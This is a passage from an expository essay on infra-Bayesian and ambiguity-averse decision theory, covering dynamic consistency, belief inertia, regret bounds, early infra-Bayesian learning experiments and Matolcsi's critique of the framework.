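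Even without the label, Al-Najjar and Weinstein have an objection to violating separability. The payoff on yellow hedged the bet on blue, but it can't do that once the agent knows the marble isn't yellow. They ask, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?"

Siniscalchi accepts their test but would apply it sooner, letting the agent think its preferences over first and studying only those it keeps. If the agent is not embarrassed by those, theorists who object to them are expressing their own taste in models. A theorist can have any two of unrestricted attitudes to unknown odds, separability, and dynamic consistency, but not all three. Hanany and Klibanoff give up separability, so their agent's later preferences depend on its plan. Another contributor to the exchange argues that choices aimed at robustness inherently depend on context and can violate the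 usual consistency conditions for good reason.

This reply shows that the agent is not incoherent, but it would show the same for almost any preference that someone kept after reflection. It also gives a designer little help, because an unbuilt machine has no considered preferences to respect. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and shares some of his opponents' misgivings about giving up separability. He suggests that evidence about how people behave may be a better guide than abstract argument. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* describes an experiment that sorts subjects into resolute, naive and sophisticated types, and rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of them. Such evidence may help an economist model people, but a designer doesn't have to build an agent that behaves as people do.

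Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to agents that keep separability and restrict their own future choices. They think a player in a game can sensibly make a commitment to influence an opponent, and a smoker can sensibly throw away cigarettes because reasoning won't remove the urge to smoke. But they say the problem for an agent with a set of priors comes only from its own model, which it can change. Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had the chance to change it. Changing the model is reasonable advice for an agent that can rewrite itself, but it doesn't produce the change Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect. In the earlier comparison of successors, the agent gained most by its own standard when it gave up separability and kept the set of priors.

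### What the agent gets for keeping its policy

McClennen defended resolute choice by pointing to what it earns. An example from Siniscalchi shows how much that can be, although Siniscalchi uses it to make a different point. The example is Ellsberg's urn again, with prizes of 10. If the agent acts before it learns anything, it can choose a ticket on "red or yellow" or a ticket on blue alone. If it waits to hear whether the marble is yellow, it collects 10 if the marble is yellow and otherwise bets on red or blue.

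Acting at once guarantees 3.33, from the ticket on "red or yellow". Waiting can guarantee 6.67, because an agent that will bet on blue if the marble isn't yellow wins on both blue and yellow, the two colors whose proportions are unknown. But an agent that updates each prior in its set separately will bet on red if the marble isn't yellow, so waiting guarantees it only 3.33 too. Siniscalchi concludes that information is valuable even to an agent with a set of priors, but that here the inability to commit exactly cancels the value of the information. An agent that gives up separability can commit without outside help, so it can guarantee 6.67.

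The policy is easiest to defend when the other branch also happens. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of the agent, all in COPY or all in REVERSE HEADS. Each copy sees a separate toss of the coin, and none learns how the others did. If every copy keeps to the plan, the company expects 62.5 in either environment. If every copy that sees heads mixes evenly instead, the company expects 75 in COPY but only 50 in REVERSE HEADS. A copy that sees heads can consider tails without caring about an outcome that didn't occur, because about fifty other copies saw tails and are being paid for it.

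With a single agent and a single toss, the plan works like insurance. Compared with mixing evenly on heads, it earns 0.25 less on heads in COPY and 0.25 more on heads in REVERSE HEADS, and it changes nothing on tails. The agent moves reward from the environment where it does well on average to the one where it does badly. The critic can reply that an agent in COPY that has seen heads isn't doing well. COPY was the better environment because of its high reward on tails, which this agent never received, but the agent still gives up 0.25 on heads.

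The disagreement is therefore about what makes an environment bad. The agent should keep to its plan if what matters is the average over everything that might have happened there, and mix evenly if what matters is only what it can still get. A defender of the plan can add that the guarantee of 0.625 was only ever available to agents that would keep to the plan on heads. An agent that switches had a guarantee of only 0.5 all along. This explains why it is good to be an agent that keeps its plans, but it may not persuade an agent that has seen heads, has no such disposition, and will never face the coin again.

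### When beliefs depend on payoffs

Giving up separability also changes what an agent can tell others about its beliefs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat beliefs as the part of an agent's preferences that changes in response to facts and nothing else. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who observed that it makes sense to ask an expert for probabilities but not for advice on what your tastes should be. If an agent's updated state depends on what it stood to win, others can't treat that state as expert opinion.

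Siniscalchi illustrates this objection with an urn in which 30 of the 90 balls are black, at most 30 are red, and the rest are yellow. The agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and bets 1 on black or red. Siniscalchi applies a version of Hanany and Klibanoff's rule. If yellow would have paid nothing, the rule keeps every distribution, so the probability of red may be anything from 0 to 1/2. If yellow would have paid 1 and the agent planned to bet on red, the rule keeps only the distribution in which red and black are equally likely. The agent's uncertainty about the odds disappears only in the second case, although the agent has received the same information in both. Siniscalchi considers this a lot to give up for dynamic consistency, since economists normally take such uncertainty to reflect how much information an agent has.

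The infra-Bayesian update discards none of the distributions, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Applying its formula to Siniscalchi's urn gives these values:

| Payoff if the ball had been yellow | Updated value of a bet on black | Updated value of a bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the agent evaluates every option as if the ball were certain to be black, and in the last row, as if black and red were equally likely. Two such agents could start with the same set, see the same evidence, and act on different odds because one of them held a ticket on yellow. Neither agent's odds would be a good answer if a third party asked how likely black is. The evidence shows only that the probability is between 1/2 and 1, which is the range that member-by-member updating gives.

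An infra-Bayesian agent could give that answer if it kept its original set and a list of its observations, since neither depends on payoffs. Its updated state alone isn't enough for someone with different interests. That person would need to calculate their own constants, which requires knowing how each distribution spread its probability over the outcomes that the update removed. The update replaced that information with one number for each distribution, calculated from the first agent's payoffs. If the agent discards its original set to save memory, then in general it can no longer inform people whose interests differ from its own.

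Kosoy's answer to a related question suggests that we shouldn't read the updated state as a description of the world. A plain set of distributions means that the true distribution is in the set, whereas a set of pairs with different constants gives a guaranteed minimum expected utility that varies with the true distribution. On this reading, the updated state depends on payoffs because it represents what the agent can still guarantee over the whole problem, not because the agent has formed a distorted belief about black and red.

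This separates belief from value by no longer treating the updated state as a belief. The problem is specific to agents with a set of priors. Siniscalchi notes that an agent whose preferences rest on a single distribution can violate separability and still judge the relative likelihood of events the same way, whatever it stood to win. For example, an updateless agent with one prior pays Omega on heads because of the $10,000 on tails, but the $10,000 doesn't affect the odds it gives the coin.

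### The authority of the starting set

An agent that keeps its original plan also keeps the set of priors that produced it, so the opinions it held when it knew least continue to affect its choices. Bayesians depend on their priors too, but in a more limited way. In ordinary problems, earlier differences between two Bayesians stop mattering once they assign the same probabilities to everything that can still happen, and shared evidence often leads them to this agreement.

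When worst-case agents keep their plans, disagreements about ruled-out branches can persist and affect what they do. Suppose two agents face the coin example and agree about everything that follows heads, but the first thinks that REVERSE HEADS yields 0.5 on tails and the second thinks that it yields 1. If the coin lands heads, the first agent says "heads" with probability 0.25. The second says it with probability 0.5, because it thinks tails would have yielded the same in both environments. If they play only once, they may never find out who was right about tails. Two precise agents who gave COPY the same probability and disagreed only about tails would have no reason to act differently on heads.

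A long history can make this worse. After many observations, every distribution in the agent's original set will have assigned a very low probability to the exact sequence it has seen, and nearly all the expected value under those distributions will come from other branches. As in the example where heads had probability 0.1, the off-branch values may then differ between environments by more than the agent can still win or lose. In that case, one environment is the worst whatever the agent does next, and the agent chooses its actions for that environment alone. Which environment that is depends on the original set, including the probabilities and values it assigned to events that never took place.

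Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. A designer who chose a single prior would therefore face a similar problem in choosing it. The designer of a plan-keeping worst-case agent has to get more right, because the starting set must be reasonable about the branches the agent will leave behind as well as the one it will be on. Open-minded updatelessness would let the agent revise its starting set when it thinks of a new hypothesis, but the revised set would then govern the agent's later choices in the same way.

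## What does permanent pessimism cost in learning and performance?

If a plan-keeping agent starts with a wide enough set of distributions, no amount of evidence will change what it does.

### A set that never narrows

Suppose an agent watches many tosses of one coin and can then bet on heads or tails for the next toss, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins 0.9 and a wrong one loses 1.1. The agent knows only that the tosses are independent and that heads has the same probability each time, so its set contains one distribution for every probability of heads from 0 to 1.

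If the coin is fair, every bet loses 0.1 on average, whatever the earlier tosses were. A fair coin can produce any sequence of tosses, so any policy that ever bets has a negative lower expectation, while never betting guarantees 0. The agent declines to bet even after a thousand heads in a row, and the infra-Bayesian update does not change this policy.

Updating each distribution in the set separately doesn't help, because each one already fixes the probability of heads. Conditioning on earlier tosses leaves its prediction for the next toss unchanged, so the probability of heads still ranges from 0 to 1 across the set. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses it as a problem for the view that a set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*,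 argues that it has another worrying consequence: an agent's beliefs may depend on whether it became aware of a possibility before or after it got its evidence.

An agent with a narrower set of distributions can learn. Suppose each distribution in the set corresponds to having already seen two imaginary tosses, h of them heads, where h can be any number between 0 and 2. After s heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads lies between s/(n + 2) and (s + 2)/(n + 2). After 70 heads in 98 tosses, this range is 0.70 to 0.72. An agent that keeps its plans can also profit with this set. If it bets that the second toss will repeat the first, it wins with probability at least 2/3 under every distribution, which guarantees an average gain of about 0.23.

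Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* argues that belief inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise beliefs, and that these beliefs also solve the cube factory puzzle. But using the narrower set of distributions instead of the wider one adds an assumption, because the narrower set excludes every distribution that assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair.

Other philosophers change the way the agent updates. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes constraints on the set as a whole. *Evidentialism, inertia and imprecise probability* argues that Henry Kyburg's system, in which conditioning is only a special case, avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances. These may be good accounts of belief, but an agent that keeps its plans can't simply adopt a new way of updating, so it has to avoid inertia through its starting beliefs. If it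 dropped the fair-coin hypothesis from its set after a thousand heads, it would bet on heads. Its original set gave that policy a negative guarantee, so before the tosses it would have wanted to prevent the change.

### Weights between hypotheses

Infra-Bayesians do this with fixed prior weights on whole hypotheses. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1/2 to a "mostly heads" hypothesis, on which the probability of heads can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and 1/2 to an "any coin" hypothesis, on which it can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent will see three tosses and considers betting on heads only if all three come up heads.

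Under "mostly heads", Murphy picks a probability of 0.6, and the policy is worth 0.6³ × 0.1, or about 0.022. Under "any coin", he picks about 0.41, and the policy is worth about −0.019. The weighted average is slightly positive, so the agent prefers this policy to never betting. If the agent saw only two tosses, betting after two heads would be worth 0.036 under "mostly heads" and −0.049 under "any coin", so it would never bet.

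This agent considers the same coins possible as the agent that never bets. It differs only in giving a separate weight to one regularity the coin might have. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism therefore say that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn.

Appel has pointed out that a hypothesis doesn't affect the agent's decision if the agent's actions make no difference under it. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis under which it always earns 0, and 0.1 to the set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS. Its best plan is then worth 0.0625 and matching the coin is worth 0.025. Both are a tenth of their former values, so their order stays the same. If the hypothesis were instead a member of the set, every plan's guarantee would fall to 0, as happened with the third environment in the earlier coin example.

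### What researchers have proved about learning

Learning theorists measure an algorithm by its regret, and for a worst-case agent they need to decide what to compare its reward with. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare it with the best available guarantee. In their setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and gets an observation, and the action and observation together determine its reward. Each hypothesis assigns every action a set of distributions over observations. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the chosen action's set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

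A model's maximin value is the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under it. Over T rounds, the regret is

T × maximin value − expected total reward,

calculated for the worst environment that fits the model.

One example is a household robot. It can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probability distributions, but it can describe people only with sets of distributions, because their behavior may depend on how the robot has treated them before.

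Several models can be true at once. If an action always yields a reward of at least 0.6, a model with a lower bound of 0.3 is true, and so is one with a lower bound of 0.6. An algorithm with low regret on every model in its class will get at least about as much reward as the most favorable true model guarantees. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about outcomes that every true model in its class allows. Diffractor and Vanessa likewise describe the guarantee as a lower bound that the agent will exceed when nobody is working against it.

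Appel and Kosoy adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent may have to give up because it can't yet tell apart models with different best actions. With sets of distributions, comparing models is asymmetric, because a model with wide sets can produce anything that a model with narrow sets can, but not the reverse. The agent also needs a way to estimate which models fit its observations, and Appel and Kosoy use one that imitates a prediction market.

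Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match exactly. They are close enough to determine which classes of models allow regret to grow more slowly than T by some power of T. In one application, the agent plays T separate episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows at most as

H × √(S³AT).

An earlier bound for this problem grew as T to the power 2/3. Under the new bound, 100 times as many episodes reduces the average regret per episode by a factor of 10, compared with about 4.6 under the old one. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows only as the square root of T.

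These results also depend on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, each action has the same set of possible distributions in every round, whatever the agent did earlier. This assumption fails for a robot that can break permanently. Learning theorists call a situation with irreversible consequences a trap. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* discusses traps and defines a class of hypotheses as learnable if, as the agent's time horizon grows, some way of choosing policies brings its average regret towards zero under every hypothesis in the class.

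Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons and can never choose again. One button leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to 0. The agent has a hypothesis for each way of assigning the rewards. If it presses a button at random, it earns 0.5 per round on average, so its expected regret is 0.5 per round under either hypothesis, however many rounds there are. Every other policy does worse under one of the hypotheses. Neither worst-case nor Bayesian reasoning solves this problem. Kosoy has proved that classes of imprecise hypotheses with finitely many states are learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

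An agent can keep its plans and still learn when its hypothesis class is learnable. Suppose some policy has an average regret of at most 0.0001 under every hypothesis. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest prior-weighted mean of these regrets, so its mean is also at most 0.0001. Regret can't be negative here, so under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01, the agent's regret is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. This guarantee weakens as the weight shrinks, so an agent that spreads its prior over a huge number of hypotheses may learn very slowly.

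An agent can need fewer hypotheses if they are imprecise. Gelb's sequence describes how an agent can merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones, treat the details as unknown, and still have performance guarantees for the detailed environment.

### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent stores a finite list of a-measures and updates their constants as the theory prescribes. When they gave it a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

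In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step, and an adversary may be choosing them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if arm 1 keeps paying more, because an adversary could be luring it to arm 1 to lower that arm's payoff later.

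Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best choice for the true environment. By that standard, the infra-Bayesian agent, which pulls arm 2, can lose 0.3 per pull, because arm 1 may yield 0.7 while arm 2 yields 0.4. An agent that always pulled arm 1 could lose 0.5. By Appel and Kosoy's standard, the infra-Bayesian agent has no regret, because no other choice guarantees more than 0.4.

The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent's failure to learn was avoidable. If it had given some weight to a hypothesis that arm 1 yields at least 0.6, and its observations had supported this, an algorithm with low regret on that hypothesis would have moved to arm 1.

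Another experiment adds the possibility of catastrophe. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, but none to whether the world is risky. The greedy Bayesian agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

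| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior probability of risk | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

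When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior and far better than one that thinks risk very unlikely. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times that of the accurate Bayesian. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm, and the accurate Bayesian's to one.

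The badly calibrated Bayesian is an extreme case. The reported figures fit a catastrophe probability of 1 percent per pull, which makes the dangerous arm worth 9.6 less per pull than the other arm in a risky world. A Bayesian that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid the dangerous arm whenever it thought the probability of a risky world was above 4 percent. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects an agent that assigns a risky world a prior probability of 1 percent when the true probability is 99 percent. A designer could get most of the same protection by giving a Bayesian agent a less confident prior.

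The experiments also included Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent followed the best policy, which is to take only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

None of these experiments tests dynamic consistency. All the tasks are stateless, meaning an action doesn't affect the agent's later options, and Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step planning to future work. A test would need a problem like the one with COPY and REVERSE HEADS. Researchers could then check whether the constants keep the agent to its plan in practice, and how much computation they require.

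### Good luck that no hypothesis explains

David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism for three months and published a largely critical review of it in 2023. He found many definitions but few results that researchers couldn't also prove about ordinary learning agents. Appel and Kosoy's bounds have since answered part of that complaint. He also argued that an agent can meet a regret bound and still behave foolishly, which the newer bounds don't rule out.

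One of his examples involves an agent that loses 10 whenever the next bit in a sequence is 1, and loses another 1 whenever it takes a useless action. Its actions don't affect the bits, and its hypotheses specify only a range for the probability of a 1 at each step. A policy of taking the useless action for as long as the bits alternate between 0 and 1 has low regret under every hypothesis, because a Murphy who could make the bits alternate would do more harm by making them all 1. If the real bits do alternate, however, an agent following this policy takes the useless action forever.

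Even incomplete hypotheses can prevent this. Suppose the real sequence has a 1 at every position that is not divisible by a square number larger than 1, so that about 61 percent of the bits are 1. A hypothesis might specify only that every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, which allows up to 67 percent of the bits to be 1. To produce the real sequence, Murphy has to give up 1s at about 6 percent of the positions, which reduces the agent's loss by about 0.59 per step. If this tricked the agent into taking the useless action every time, its loss would rise by 1 per step, so Murphy would gain overall. An agent with low regret on this hypothesis therefore can't be tricked into taking the useless action every time.

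The agent's regret bound gives it a reason to avoid a mistake only if its hypotheses explain its good luck closely enough that the unexplained part is worth less than the loss from the mistake. Matolcsi doubts that a manageable number of hypotheses could do this everywhere. He imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The rain then stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its hypotheses explains why a hostile world would allow this luck. Its regret bound then no longer gives it a reason to keep its hand off the stove.

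Kosoy grants that the bound alone doesn't prevent an agent from touching the stove. She replies that a natural learning algorithm follows the best policy under some hypothesis that still seems plausible, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so. She also suggests that an agent with enough hypotheses can never completely rule out that touching the stove does some good, and may have to try it occasionally. Matolcsi accepts that every agent has to explore, but still finds it strange that good weather could lead an agent to disregard what it learned about stoves.

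This criticism applies to the worst-case rule, because the gap arises from assuming that an adversary controls everything the agent can't explain. But Bayesian learners have similar gaps when the true environment is outside their hypotheses, so the criticism doesn't favor them. Matolcsi himself thought infra-Bayesianism improved on the classical theory in this respect, though he couldn't tell by how much.

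### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's most serious objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which hypotheses describe the universe from the outside and the agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs. In its original form, physicalism assumes the monotonicity principle, under which no computation can have negative value. Such an agent would create a person and torture them for a hundred years if a child got an ice cream as a result, because the ice cream has some value and the torture can't count against it. Matolcsi considers physicalism a failed framework for this reason.

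He also argues that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same conclusion if additional copies of an identical experience matter less and less. Suppose a particular kind of suffering lowers utility by 10 if it happens anywhere, further copies of it have no effect, and the ice cream adds 1. If the agent's set includes the possibility that this suffering is already happening in an unobserved part of the universe, refusing has a lower expectation of −10 and accepting has one of −9, so the agent accepts.

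Kosoy replies that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows any program to be running somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because the assumption gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its model of the world, but she doesn't know whether it is necessary. She has also argued that in a finite universe, creating suffering would take up room that the agent could use for something better. Matolcsi doesn't want safety to depend on that argument. Kosoy later proposed a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle, although she still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

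The worst-case rule by itself doesn't stop an agent from treating suffering as bad. In the examples with utilities from 0 to 1, 0 is the worst outcome on the scale, so a designer can put torture there and an ordinary life at 0.9. But in the original form of infra-Bayesian physicalism, 0 is the value of a computation that doesn't run, and nothing can be worse than that, including suffering.

Matolcsi's argument about ordinary infra-Bayesianism depends on what the designer includes in the set. Suppose the agent gives weight w to a separate hypothesis that the suffering isn't happening anywhere else. Refusing is then worth −10 × (1 − w) and accepting is still worth −9, so the agent refuses if w is above 0.1. A designer can avoid this result without abandoning the worst-case rule, provided the theory permits such a hypothesis.

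### Less pessimistic rules

The infra-Bayesian update doesn't require the agent to be pessimistic. It preserves the value of a whole plan under each distribution, so any rule that ranks plans only by those values ranks them the same way after an observation.

The agent could, for example, minimize its largest regret. Its regret under a distribution is the expected value of the best policy for that distribution minus the expected value of its own policy. Minimizing the largest regret is equivalent to using the worst-case rule with different starting constants, because the agent subtracts the best possible expected value under each distribution from that distribution's constant. Another rule, associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages a policy's highest and lowest expected values. To use it, the agent should keep only the pairs that come from its original distributions, since the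 extra pairs in an infradistribution don't affect the minimum but can raise the maximum.

Both rules avoid inertia in the betting problem. Suppose the agent can see 101 tosses and then bet on the side that came up more often.

| Measure | Never bet | Back the more frequent side | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation | 0 | −0.1 | never bet |
| Largest regret | 0.9 | 0.1 | back the more frequent side |
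| Average of highest and lowest expected values | 0 | 0.4 | back the more frequent side |

This weakens the agent's guarantees. In the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, minimizing the largest regret means saying "heads" on heads with probability 0.5, which guarantees 0.5 instead of 0.625. Hurwicz's rule with equal weights gives every such probability the same score, so the agent might choose one that guarantees only 0.25.

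An agent that minimizes regret also has to keep using the benchmark it calculated at the start. In the experiment with 200 numbered cards, betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones has a maximum regret of 67 cards, compared with 68 for betting on red in both cases. If the agent learns that the card is odd and recalculates regret for the odd cards alone, blue has a maximum regret of 67 and red 34, so it switches to red and breaks its plan.

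Adding an option can also reverse the preferences of an agent that minimizes its largest regret. Suppose one option pays 6 in environment A and 2 in environment B, while another pays 3 in A and 4 in B. Their largest regrets are 2 and 3, so the agent chooses the first. If someone adds a third option that pays 0 in A and 8 in B, the largest regrets of the original two become 6 and 4, and the agent chooses the second. The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem, because an option's guaranteed payoff doesn't depend on which other options are available.

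A demanding benchmark can also make learning harder. Appel and Kosoy explain that adversarial reinforcement learning usually measures regret against the best action in hindsight. For some problems in which nature chooses from sets of distributions, any algorithm's regret by that measure grows exponentially with episode length. They avoid this result by measuring regret against the best guarantee instead.

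A designer could also limit pessimism to hypotheses that the evidence still supports. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent? (2024)* does this for AI guardrails, using Bayesian posterior probabilities to search for cautious but plausible hypotheses. Such a guardrail only has to estimate the danger of an action, so it has no long-term plan to keep. If an agent used the same filter to choose its own bets, then after a thousand heads it would stop considering the hypothesis that the coin is fair and bet on heads, which its original worst-case plan ruled out.
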